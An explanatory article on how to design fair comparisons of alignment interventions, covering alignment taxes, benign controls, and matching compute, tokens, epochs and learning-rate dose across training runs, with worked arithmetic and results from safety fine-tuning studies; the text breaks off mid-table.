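# Matching compute, tokens and epochs when comparing alignment interventions

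## Alignment taxes and training budgets

An alignment intervention is any change to an AI model's training that is meant to make the model safer, more honest or better at doing what people intend. These changes sometimes make the model worse at other work, such as mathematics or translation, and researchers call that loss an alignment tax. To measure it, they train versions of a language model under different conditions and compare the test scores. Each condition, or arm, is a combination of data, method and settings. Ideally the arms differ only in the intervention, but they can easily differ in the amount of training too.

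Suppose a team wants to know which of two safety datasets does less harm to a model's mathematical skill. One has 1,000 examples and the other 10,000. The team trains a copy of the same model on each, with identical settings: three passes through the data, in batches of 32 examples. The model's weights are updated once per batch, so the first copy receives about 94 updates and the second about 938. The second copy then scores four points lower in mathematics. Something in the larger dataset may be bad for mathematical skill, or ten times as much training on anything other than mathematics might equally have had the same effect. Although the settings were identical, the team cannot tell from the two scores which explanation is right.

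### What counts as a tax

LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines the term broadly, as any extra developer time, compute or loss of performance that comes with building an aligned system rather than an unaligned one. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI alignment team that built the early assistant model InstructGPT, separated three kinds of tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax is a drop in some capability compared with the unaligned model. A development tax is what the developer spends on alignment, including researchers' time, compute and payments to the people who supply feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one. That delay was about nine months for GPT-3, the model underneath InstructGPT, and Leike estimated that the same work took three months by the time he was writing.

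Most experiments measure performance taxes, and "alignment tax" without a qualifier usually means a performance tax. "Safety tax" is a common name for the same loss when the intervention is safety training. The tax can be negative, since alignment training sometimes raises benchmark scores.

Leike also proposed converting a performance tax into money by estimating how much extra inference compute the aligned model needs to recover the old score. If it must always write two responses and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs the best of four responses on a tenth of tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%, but counting only the three extra responses, as in the first case, gives 30%.

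The division matters for training budgets because a developer can often trade one tax for another. A team that trains its aligned model for longer, or searches harder for good settings, may recover the lost mathematics performance. This reduces the performance tax but increases the development tax, so a paper that reports only test scores will understate the intervention's total tax.

Two papers brought the term into experimental work. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested models at Anthropic with and without a long prompt containing fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant behaved well. On two programming tests, the prompt lowered the smaller models' scores but raised those of the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a language-modelling test, it slightly lowered scores for models of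 every size, although changes in the test's formatting had a much larger effect. Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so the two conditions could not differ in training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained GPT-3 on human feedback to make InstructGPT and found lower scores on several public tests of reading comprehension, commonsense inference and translation. Mixing in pretraining data reduced these losses. Their baseline was GPT-3 before this training, so the loss they called an alignment tax includes any effect that further training would have had by itself.

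Ouyang and colleagues report that the largest InstructGPT model used 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised training and 60 for reinforcement learning, or about 0.13% and 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day.) Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT's whole development cost was 5–20% of GPT-3's. The first two percentages compare compute and Leike's compares development costs, but the gap suggests that much of the expense lay outside the final training runs.

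The term "alignment tax" long had no formal definition. Young (2026) observes in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* that researchers use it informally and measure it as the difference in benchmark scores before and after alignment. Young proposes treating safety and each capability as directions in the space of a model's internal representations. The tax rate is then the squared length of the part of the safety direction that lies within the space the capability directions span. At a rate of 0, a developer can improve safety without changing these capabilities, while at 1 every gain in safety also changes some capability. The theory rests on strong simplifying assumptions, but it matters for training budgets because it implies that the change in a capability is proportional to how far training moves the representations. A model that has moved twice as far in the same direction therefore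 loses twice as much, even though the tax rate is the same. If two models have moved different distances, the difference in their losses can't be attributed to the interventions alone.

### The training methods and their vocabulary

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Pretraining adjusts its weights, also called parameters, so that the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text. Most alignment interventions come after pretraining and use one or more of the methods below.

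Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training in which the model learns to imitate responses written by a person or another model. For each prompt in the dataset, SFT raises the probability the model assigns to the response paired with it.

Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse. The standard form is direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning. Let m(y) be the log-probability of response y under the model being trained, minus its log-probability under a frozen reference copy. The loss on a pair is −log σ(β[m(better) − m(worse)]), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference copy. DPO is an offline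 method, so it trains on a fixed dataset and generates no text during training.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model trains on rollouts, which are its own responses to prompts. A reward model or an automatic check scores each rollout, and an algorithm, commonly PPO or GRPO, makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the model drifts from its starting point, as Ouyang and colleagues did.

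The usual measure of that drift is KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. In the *Definitions & Background* chapter of his online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert defines it as D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log[P(x)/Q(x)]. Here P can be the trained model's distribution over responses and Q the original model's. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. If the original model gives two answers equal probability and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%, it is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms). Lambert describes much research on these methods as working out how best to use a "KL budget", a limit on how far the model may move from its starting point.

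A few terms describe the mechanics of a run:

- A batch is the group of examples that the software processes together, and an update step is the one change to the weights that it computes from a batch.
- An epoch is one full pass through the training set. In the example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, 1,000 examples in batches of 50 make an epoch of 20 steps.
- The learning rate scales how far each step moves the weights. A rate of 0.3 moves them three times as far as a rate of 0.1 for the same batch.
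- A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the examples. Repeating a run with new seeds shows its natural variation. If seeds alone shift a mathematics score by two points, a one-point tax from a single pair of runs means little.

Alignment recipes use very different amounts of training data. Lambert gives about 10,000 examples for the supervised stage of InstructGPT and about a million for the same stage of Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024. Tülu 3 then adds about a million preference pairs and ends with RL on about 10,000 prompts. A comparison between two recipes, or between stages of one recipe, therefore involves very unequal amounts of training unless researchers equalise them.

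### Counting steps, tokens and compute

Simple arithmetic ties these quantities together. Take n unique examples, E epochs, a batch size of B and an average length of L tokens per example. The number of update steps is

S = nE/B

and the number of tokens processed, counting repeats, is

T = nEL.

In the opening example, three epochs at a batch size of 32 come to 93.75 steps for 1,000 examples and 937.5 for 10,000. Real counts differ by a step or two because neither dataset divides evenly into batches of 32. The smaller dataset takes 96 steps if the software keeps the incomplete batch at the end of each epoch, and 93 if it drops it.

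The token budget T depends on what L includes. Many SFT programs compute the loss on the response alone, but the model still has to process the prompt, so L should include both when measuring compute. A paper that counts only response tokens will understate compute, most of all on datasets with long prompts and short responses.

The usual measure of compute is FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations a run uses. For a model with N parameters, training takes roughly

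C ≈ 6NT.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used this estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, their study of how performance grows with scale. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, in How To Scale Your Model, derives the 6 step by step. Running the model forwards over a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Learning from that token requires two sets of derivatives, one for the weights and one to pass the error back to earlier layers, and each takes another 2N, for a total of 6N. Generating text or scoring existing text requires only the forward pass, so it takes about 2N operations per token.

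The estimate leaves out the compute used by attention, the operation that relates each token to the others in the text. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that attention uses more compute than everything else once a text is longer than about eight times the model's internal width, or about 64,000 tokens for a large model with a width of 8,000. In mixture-of-experts models, where each token passes through only some of the parameters, N should be the number of active parameters. The formula gives a theoretical count of operations, which *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses instead of measured processor time. This makes figures comparable across machines but doesn't show how efficiently each machine ran.

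If the model has 7 billion parameters and each example has 500 tokens, training on the smaller dataset in the opening example uses 1.5 million tokens and about 6.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. Training on the larger dataset uses ten times as many of both.

Matching examples, epochs and batch size does not guarantee matched compute when the methods differ. For a model with N parameters, training on a 500-token SFT example takes about 6N × 500 = 3,000N FLOPs. A DPO pair with the same prompt has two responses, so the model trains on about 1,000 tokens (6,000N) and the reference copy also scores them (2,000N). The total is 8,000N, so DPO uses about 2.7 times as much compute as SFT for the same number of steps. Scoring the data once with the reference copy and storing the results can lower the ratio to about 2.2 over three epochs. RL also requires compute to generate and score each rollout before training on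 it.

The identities can also be used to check published figures. The published figure for InstructGPT's supervised training is 4.9 petaflop/s-days, or about 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Dividing by 6 × 175 billion parameters gives about 400 million tokens, which is about 1,900 tokens per example over 13,000 prompts and 16 epochs. That is close to GPT-3's context window of 2,048 tokens, possibly because the estimate treated every example as filling the window. If so, InstructGPT trained on fewer tokens of real text than this calculation gives, perhaps far fewer, and a rival method matched to the published compute would get more real training than InstructGPT did.

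### What a comparison can hold fixed

The token budget T equals nEL, where n is the number of examples, E is the number of epochs and L is the average example length in tokens. Two arms whose examples differ in average length therefore can't have the same number of examples, epochs and tokens all at once.

Alignment data run into this constantly, because a refusal can be one sentence and a careful answer several paragraphs. Suppose one arm trains on long answers averaging 800 tokens, prompt included, and another on short refusals averaging 100. The options for the short arm look like this:

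| Arm | Unique examples | Epochs | Batch size | Steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 1,000 | 3 | 32 | 94 | 2.4 million |
| Refusals, same examples and epochs | 1,000 | 3 | 32 | 94 | 0.3 million |
| Refusals, more examples | 8,000 | 3 | 32 | 750 | 2.4 million |
| Refusals, more epochs | 1,000 | 24 | 32 | 750 | 2.4 million |
| Refusals, more examples and a larger batch | 8,000 | 3 | 256 | 94 | 2.4 million |

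Every way of equalising the tokens changes something else. Using eight times as many examples also gives eight times the variety, and that many examples may not exist. Training for 24 epochs shows the model each example 24 times. Increasing the batch size from 32 to 256 restores the step count, but a learning rate that suited the smaller batches may no longer work well.

Which quantity to match depends on the question. A developer with a fixed computing budget wants to know which data produce the best model within that budget, and should match FLOPs. A researcher who suspects that refusals themselves harm mathematical ability has more reason to match steps and learning rate, since those govern how often and how far the weights move, and to accept unequal token counts. Either design can be fair, but readers can interpret the result only if the paper states which quantity was held fixed and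 why.

A quantity left unmatched may act as a confound: a difference between the arms, other than the one under study, that could itself produce the difference in results. The opening example shows how a confound enters the arithmetic. Write f(large, 938) for the mathematics score after 938 steps on the larger dataset, and so on. The gap that the team observed splits into two parts:

f(large, 938) − f(small, 94) = [f(large, 938) − f(large, 94)] + [f(large, 94) − f(small, 94)].

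The first bracket is the effect of the extra training, and the second is the difference between the datasets at 94 steps. If the scores were 55 and 59, and a third run on the larger dataset for only 94 steps scored 58.5, then 3.5 points of the four-point difference came from the extra steps and half a point came from the data. The third run is still an imperfect match for the run on the smaller dataset, because it uses about 3,000 different examples once each, while the other uses 1,000 examples three times each. Training for three epochs on 1,000 examples drawn at random from the larger dataset would remove that difference.

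The first bracket can have either sign, so a mismatch can bias a tax upwards or downwards. If additional steps degrade existing skills, the tax will look too large for the arm with more steps. An aligned arm that stops early may keep its mathematical ability because it has hardly changed, and its tax will look too small. The tax will also look too small if the extra training includes material that improves general ability and so offsets a real loss. Unequal training between two arms establishes only that a bias is possible. Finding its size and direction takes another run with the training matched.

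## Separating the effect of alignment from the effect of further training

Researchers usually measure an alignment tax by comparing the aligned model with the original model, which received no further training. As with InstructGPT, the measured difference mixes the effect of the alignment data with the effect that the same amount of training on other data would have had.

### The two parts of a measured tax

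A third arm can separate the two effects. A benign control is a copy of the original model that researchers train on harmless, unrelated data. It gets the same update budget as the aligned model, which means the same number of steps, batch size and learning rate. Write B for the original model's score on some capability test, C for the control's score and A for the aligned model's. The before-and-after tax is then a sum:

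B − A = (B − C) + (C − A).

The first bracket is the loss from further training in general, and the second is the loss from the alignment data. Without the control, researchers can measure only the sum of the two.

As with unequal step counts, the bias can go either way. The scores in this table are invented:

| Invented case | Original (B) | Control (C) | Aligned (A) | Before-and-after tax | From further training | From alignment data |
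|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training erodes the skill | 70 | 64 | 62 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Further training improves the score | 70 | 75 | 69 | 1 | −5 | 6 |

In the first case, training on anything other than mathematics makes the model forget some mathematics, so six of the eight points in the before-and-after tax have nothing to do with alignment. In the second case, the original model often fails to put its final answer where the marking program can find it, and training on almost any tidy set of questions and answers fixes this. The resulting gain offsets most of the damage, so the tax appears to be one point even though the alignment data lowered the score by six.

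The total still matters to a developer, because in the first case the released model will be eight points worse whatever the cause. Knowing the split helps the developer decide how to respond. Gentler training, or mixing in some mathematics, might recover the six points without changing the alignment data. The split also helps in judging whether safety and capability conflict, since only the second bracket is evidence that they do.

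Adding a control also adds noise. The original model is one fixed set of weights, but the control and the aligned model both come from training runs that involve randomness. If the random seed alone gives each trained model's score a standard deviation of two points, the difference between their scores, C − A, has a standard deviation of about 2.8. Confirming the two-point effect in the first case would then take several pairs of runs.

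### Safety training on reasoning models

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, made the before-and-after comparison on large reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Their main model was s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that had already gone through reasoning training. They measured its accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500) and graduate-level science (GPQA). They also asked it 1,000 harmful questions and recorded the percentage it answered harmfully, which they call the harmful score.

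They then fine-tuned all of the model's weights on 1,000 safety examples for five epochs at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. One arm used DirectRefusal, a dataset they built, in which every response has the same one-sentence chain of thought, "I should not answer this question!", and then a refusal. The other arm used 1,000 harmful prompts from the existing SafeChain dataset, with responses that reason at length before refusing.

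| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Mean accuracy | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |

The model's test scores fell by 30.9 points after training on the short refusals (DirectRefusal) and by 7.1 points after training on the reasoned ones. After DirectRefusal, the model scored lower than it had before its reasoning training.

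No arm was trained on an equal amount of non-safety data, so the experiment includes B and A but not C. Both recipes, at these settings, made this model worse at reasoning, but without C we can't tell how much of either loss came from the safety content. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. That conclusion is stronger than the design supports, because five epochs on 1,000 cookery questions with one-line answers might have done similar damage.

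The two safety arms are a partial check on each other. They had equal numbers of examples and epochs, and therefore equal numbers of steps if they shared a batch size, which the paper does not give. The SafeChain arm took 1.47 times as long to train because its responses are longer, yet it lost 24 points less. More training therefore can't explain why DirectRefusal did more damage. The cause must be the data, though the arms differ in their prompts as well as in response length and style.

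Safety training may lower accuracy for reasons other than safer behaviour. In one of their smaller experiments, Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test on LIMO32B, another reasoning model built on the same base. SafeChain lowered its accuracy from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its harmful score went from 29.5 to 30.5. Because the model became no safer on this measure, safer behaviour does not explain the loss of accuracy. The loss could be a general effect of further training, or of imitating another model's way of reasoning.

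### The conflict with the SafeChain results

Huang and colleagues present their finding as a contradiction of the paper that introduced the SafeChain dataset. In that paper, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, reported that the data made two smaller reasoning models safer while preserving their reasoning, with gains on some tests. The two experiments have little in common beyond the dataset:

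| | Jiang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues, SafeChain arm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | R1-7B and R1-8B | Three 32B reasoning models |
| Unique examples | 40,000 | 1,000 |
| Examples with harmless prompts | 22,112 | None |
| Epochs | 2 | 5 |
| Examples processed, counting repeats | 80,000 | 5,000 |
| Learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Capability tests | Three in mathematics, three in coding | Two in mathematics, one in science |

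Jiang and colleagues found the smaller loss even though their models processed sixteen times as many examples. Their lower learning rate could explain this, since learning rate also affects forgetting, and so could the harmless prompts that make up over half of their data. The match between model and data may also contribute, because an R1 model wrote the SafeChain responses and both models they trained come from the same R1 series. Neither paper varied these factors one at a time.

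The *Safety Tax* results give some support to the third explanation. One of the three 32B models, DeepSeek32B, also belongs to the R1 series, and its GPQA score fell by only 1.0 point after training on SafeChain. Huang and colleagues suggest that data close to a model's own way of writing does less damage. They also point out that the safety gain was smaller, as the harmful score fell only from 50.7 to 42.1.

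Jiang and colleagues' results are mixed on the two tests that both papers used. R1-7B fell from 40.0% to 33.3% on AIME 2024 and barely changed on MATH-500. R1-8B rose from 16.7% to 43.3% on AIME 2024 and fell from 86.6% to 83.2% on MATH-500. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so R1-7B's drop on it is two problems and R1-8B's gain is eight.

The more consistent gains were in coding. On HumanEval, a test of short programs, R1-7B rose from 39.0% to 63.4%. But Jiang and colleagues also trained an arm on the same 40,000 prompts with answers from GPT-3.5, an older, non-reasoning model, and that arm reached 62.2%. Almost all of the gain therefore appeared without SafeChain's long reasoning. The second arm isn't a benign control, because it contains the same safety prompts, but its result makes a general effect of further training more likely. The original models may have scored low because they formatted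 their code badly or repeated themselves. Jiang and colleagues had to add a repetition penalty in the coding tests.

The GPT-3.5 arm also resembles the second invented case. R1-7B fell from 39.3% to 14.5% on LiveCodeBench, a harder coding test. This drop barely shows in its average over all six tests, which fell only from 53.6% to 52.3% because gains on HumanEval and another easy coding test offset most of the losses.

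### How much depends on the responses

Other experiments held the amount of safety data fixed and changed the responses. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, compared six styles of safe response on four reasoning models. Each training set had about 1,000 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones. A 32-billion-parameter R1 model started with a mean reasoning score of 73.5. The five styles that included some reasoning left it between 73.0 and 75.6, while the sixth, an empty chain of thought followed by a stock refusal, cut it to 54.4.

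This pattern limits how large the general effect of further training can be for that model. If training on any 1,100 examples did serious damage at these settings, all six arms should have shown it, unless the safety reasoning happened to bring an equal benefit. The empty-thinking arm also gained no extra safety from its loss of reasoning. Attacks on it succeeded 26.7% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the arm with short reasoning.

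The damage from empty thinking varied by model. Qwen3-14B lost almost nothing in mathematics but fell from 63.9% to 25.9% on LiveCodeBench, and the 7-billion-parameter R1 model had the same mean score before and after. Zhang and colleagues also found that much higher learning rates damaged reasoning, so their near-zero losses in reasoning depended on the settings they chose as well as on the data.

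In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept the safety prompts and training settings the same and changed only the wording of the responses. They asked the model they were about to train, s1.1-7B, to restate each chain of thought and answer in its own words. A filter replaced rambling or off-topic rewrites with the original text. They trained one copy of the model on the original responses and another on the rewritten ones, for five epochs each at the learning rate used in *Safety Tax*.

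| Safety dataset | Reasoning before training | After original responses | After rewritten responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 |
| R1-ACT | 57.8 | 21.1 | 42.3 |
| STAR-1 | 57.8 | 40.7 | 44.1 |

With DirectRefusal, rewriting cut the tax from 39 points to nine, while the average safety score fell only from 99.5 to 96.3. Most of the tax on that dataset therefore came from how the refusals were worded. The remaining nine points could come from the safety content or from further training in general, and Xie and colleagues had no non-safety arm to separate the two. Rewriting probably also changed the length of the responses, so the token budgets may not have matched.

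How much reasoning ability a model loses in safety training also depends on which weights the training changes. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Training on refusal data with LoRA made models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their reasoning close to its original level.

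A small loss of reasoning accuracy means little, however, if training has hardly changed the model. When Xie and colleagues used a memory-saving form of LoRA on the original DirectRefusal responses, reasoning held at 58.0, but the average safety score stayed at its starting value of 38.3. With the rewritten responses, the same procedure raised safety to 98.7 and left reasoning at 59.2. That result is strong evidence that a model of this size can learn to refuse without losing accuracy on these tests.

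Researchers can also isolate the effect of safety data by mixing it into an earlier stage of training. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that training on harmless reasoning problems weakens a model's safety, and that including as few as 50 safety examples restores it with no loss of reasoning ability. The models trained with and without the safety examples learn from the same reasoning data, so comparing them cancels most of the general effect of training. This comparison measures a slightly different effect from the one in *Safety Tax*, where the safety examples came afterwards and on their own.

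### Matched controls for the side effects of defences

Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, did train benign controls. They wanted to know whether a defence against one risk makes another risk worse, for example whether training a model to forget private information makes it more willing to help with crimes. Their measure is the relative change in a risk score:

relative change = 100% × (score after − score before) / score before.

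In controlled experiments on three models, Meng and colleagues found a statistically significant rise in a risk outside the defence's target in 42 of 97 comparisons. These risks concern safety, fairness or privacy rather than capability, but the effect of alignment can be separated from that of further training in the same way. Meng and colleagues picked four of the increases and trained a control for each by ordinary SFT on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Each control used the same number of steps, batch size and learning rate as its defence, and updated the parameters in broadly the same way.

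| Model and defence | Risk that rose | Change with defence | Change with control | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, privacy defence (NPO) | Misuse | +35.2% | −5.8% | 41.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fairness defence (Unbias) | Privacy agreement | +35.7% | +10.1% | 25.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fairness defence (Unbias) | Privacy agreement | +19.6% | −12.5% | 32.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, fairness defence (Task Vector) | Misuse | +56.3% | +19.9% | 36.4 |

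Misuse is the share of harmful instructions that the model fails to refuse. Privacy agreement measures how far the model's judgements about sharing personal information differ from people's. In the first row, the defence raised the misuse score from 0.371 to 0.502.

None of the controls reproduced the full side effect, which supported the original finding in all four cases, but they changed the effect's estimated size. In the first and third rows, mathematics training lowered the risk, so the before-and-after figure understated the defence's effect. In the other two, it raised the risk, and further training alone could account for 28% and 35% of the reported increases.

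The other 38 increases have no controls, so these four cases don't settle what caused them. Meng and colleagues repeated each evaluation five times with different seeds for generating answers, but this doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs. Matching steps also doesn't guarantee that the weights moved equally far, because the defences use different training objectives from SFT. Meng and colleagues caution that the controls can't rule out every general effect of updating a model.

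### Choosing the control data

GSM8K was a reasonable choice for those tests, because practice at arithmetic doesn't directly teach a model about privacy or crime. It would be a poor control for measuring an alignment tax on mathematical reasoning. If GSM8K raised the control's mathematics score by five points, those points would appear in C − A as damage from the alignment data.

Harmless datasets differ in their side effects, so avoiding the tested skill is not enough. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,000 examples from each of two such datasets, with matched settings. AM-DeepSeek contains long chains of thought on mathematics, code and general problems, while MetaMathQA contains step-by-step mathematics solutions without the tags that mark a chain of thought.

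| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmful requests fulfilled | GPQA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.0% | 29.7% | 4.2% |
| After AM-DeepSeek | 20.3% | 28.6% | 5.8% |
| After MetaMathQA | 12.7% | 24.8% | 0.4% |

A researcher using AM-DeepSeek as the control would conclude that further training doubles the rate of harmful answers and lowers the GPQA score by about a point. With MetaMathQA, they would find a small rise in harmful answers and a five-point drop on GPQA. So B − C depends on the choice of control as well as on the model and the update budget. Zhu and colleagues note that their swap changes both the tags and the dataset, and doesn't isolate the effect of response length or subject matter.

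The same paper shows that training without any alignment data can cause a large loss. After LoRA training on 24,337 AM-DeepSeek examples, Ministral 3 3B fell from 41.5% to 19.0% on GPQA and from 26.3% to 2.9% on AIME 2024. GPQA questions have four options, so 19.0% is below chance, and part of the drop may come from the model failing to answer in the expected format. If those examples had been refusals, the same drop in a before-and-after comparison would have looked like a severe safety tax.

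Safety comparisons need controls just as much. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compared a model fine-tuned on harmful data with one fine-tuned on harmless data. The original model refused 87% of harmful requests and the harmless control refused 79%, but the test was small and this difference is within its noise. The model fine-tuned on harmful data complied with 38% of harmful requests, up from 13% for the original. If the control's eight-point drop in refusals is real, fine-tuning in general caused about a third of that 25-point rise.

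The most closely matched control keeps the intervention's prompts and changes only the responses. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) used such controls to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. Nearly every harmful dataset had a control with the same prompts, subject and format but acceptable responses. The overall shift towards misbehaviour was near zero for the controls and 0.233 for the harmful datasets. But one control, a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model trained on secure code, shifted by 0.275, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Averaging over controls would hide that exception, so each intervention needs its own control.

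This kind of matching is difficult for safety training because the natural counterpart of a refusal is a helpful answer to the same harmful prompt, which is not benign data. Researchers therefore have to change the prompts and match the format instead. They also have to consider how far the responses are from what the model would have written anyway. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) treats that distance as a separate variable. It compares 1,000 ordinary instruction examples with a set whose prompts were rewritten to increase the distance between the model's existing behaviour and the target answers, which stay harmless.

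For DirectRefusal, two controls would divide the tax more usefully than one. The first control, with score C₁, would train on harmless prompts with long responses in the model's own words. The second, with score C₂, would train on the same prompts with one fixed sentence of thought and a short answer. The tax then has three parts:

B − A = (B − C₁) + (C₁ − C₂) + (C₂ − A).

The three terms are the losses from further training, from short formulaic responses and from learning to refuse. The two controls would train on different numbers of tokens for the same number of steps, so the estimated loss from short formulaic responses would include any effect of that difference. Results from Zhang and colleagues and from Xie and colleagues suggest that this loss is the largest of the three for some models, but neither experiment included an arm without safety data, so the loss from learning to refuse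 remains unmeasured.

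## Unequal steps and stopping points

Even when an aligned model and its benign control take the same number of update steps, training may move one of them much further than the other. The distance also depends on the batch size, the learning rate and the schedule by which the learning rate changes. Test scores can fall and then recover during training, so the size of an alignment tax, and even its sign, can depend on when researchers stop training.

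### How far training moves a model

Write θ₀ for the model's weights before training and θ(S) for its weights after S steps. Then

θ(S) = θ₀ − (η₁u₁ + η₂u₂ + … + η_S u_S),

where η₁ is the learning rate at step 1 and u₁ is the update that the optimiser computes from the first batch, and so on. AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales its updates so that their size depends mainly on the learning rate. The sum of the learning rates,

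H = η₁ + η₂ + … + η_S,

is therefore a rough measure of the dose of training. At a constant rate η, H is ηS. If the rate starts at η and falls to zero along a straight line or a cosine curve, H is about half that. Two runs of 94 steps at constant rates of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 1 × 10⁻⁵ have equal steps, but the first has five times the dose.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026), which tests a defence against emergent misalignment, gives an example of dose matching. In the main experiments, the learning rate fell linearly from 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ to zero over one epoch. Longer runs used a constant 3.75 × 10⁻⁵, half the starting rate, so that the first epoch would move the model roughly as far as in the main experiments.

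H overstates the distance because updates partly cancel. The distance would grow in proportion to the number of steps, S, if every update pointed the same way, but only with the square root of S if the directions were random. Smaller batches give noisier updates, which cancel more, so halving the batch size at a fixed number of epochs doubles S but usually increases the distance by less than a factor of two.

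Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how these settings affect safety. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for one epoch on Alpaca, a harmless set of general instructions, and had GPT-4 judge its answers to harmful requests. Before this training, the model gave highly harmful answers 0.3% of the time.

| Highly harmful answers after one epoch | Batch size 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
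|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 46.4% | 37.9% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

The two runs in each column used the same data and number of steps, yet the higher learning rate roughly doubled the harm. Matching H would not have solved the problem either. The run with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 128 took an eighth as many steps as the run with a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 16. If both used the same schedule shape, the large-batch run had less than a third of the other's H, but it did more harm (34.2% against 23.6%). The small-batch run may have done less harm because its updates were noisier.

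Harm is also not proportional to dose. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found that harmfulness rose to a plateau at learning rates above 5 × 10⁻⁵. Two arms on such a plateau can have the same safety score despite very different doses.

Below the plateau, harm can also lag behind the dose. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples and tracked how far its weights moved in a "danger direction", the direction in which training on harmful data moves them. The weights first moved quickly, from 0 to 6.0 on their scale, while the model's safety score fell only from about 5.0 to 4.0. The movement then slowed, but the score fell below 1.0. This pattern does not fit a proportional relation between distance and loss, like the one in Young's theory of the alignment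 tax. A researcher who stopped training after the first phase would have reported only a mild loss of safety.

Distance in weights is one way to measure a dose. Another is KL divergence from the original model, which some researchers use to predict forgetting.

### Checkpoints from an unfinished schedule

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. Researchers often save several in one long run and treat each as the result of a shorter run. This is reasonable when the learning rate is constant, but when it decays, the checkpoint differs from the model a shorter run would produce.

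The first is the dose. Under a cosine schedule with no warm-up, the first half of the steps contains about 82% of the total H, because the rate is highest early. A run with half as many steps and the same peak rate would receive only 50% of that total. The halfway checkpoint has therefore received about 1.6 times the dose of the completed short run in the same number of steps.

The second difference is that the short run finishes its learning-rate decay. While the rate is high, each update tends to overshoot, and the weights jump around the values that would fit the data best. Lowering the rate lets them settle. A checkpoint from the middle of a long run hasn't gone through this last phase, so its scores may be noisier or lower than those of a model that completed its schedule.

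In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with no instruction training, on 20,480 mathematics problems with long chains of thought. Their main run lasted eight epochs, or 640 steps. The learning rate warmed up to 5 × 10⁻⁵ over the first tenth of the run, then followed a cosine decay. At step 80, the end of the first epoch, it was still above 99% of its peak. A separate one-epoch run also took 80 steps but ended with a learning rate near zero. If both runs used the same proportion of warm-up, H, the learning rate summed over steps, was about 20% larger for the main run's step-80 checkpoint than for the one-epoch run.

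| Test | Original model | Completed one-epoch run | Step 80 of the eight-epoch run (three seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|
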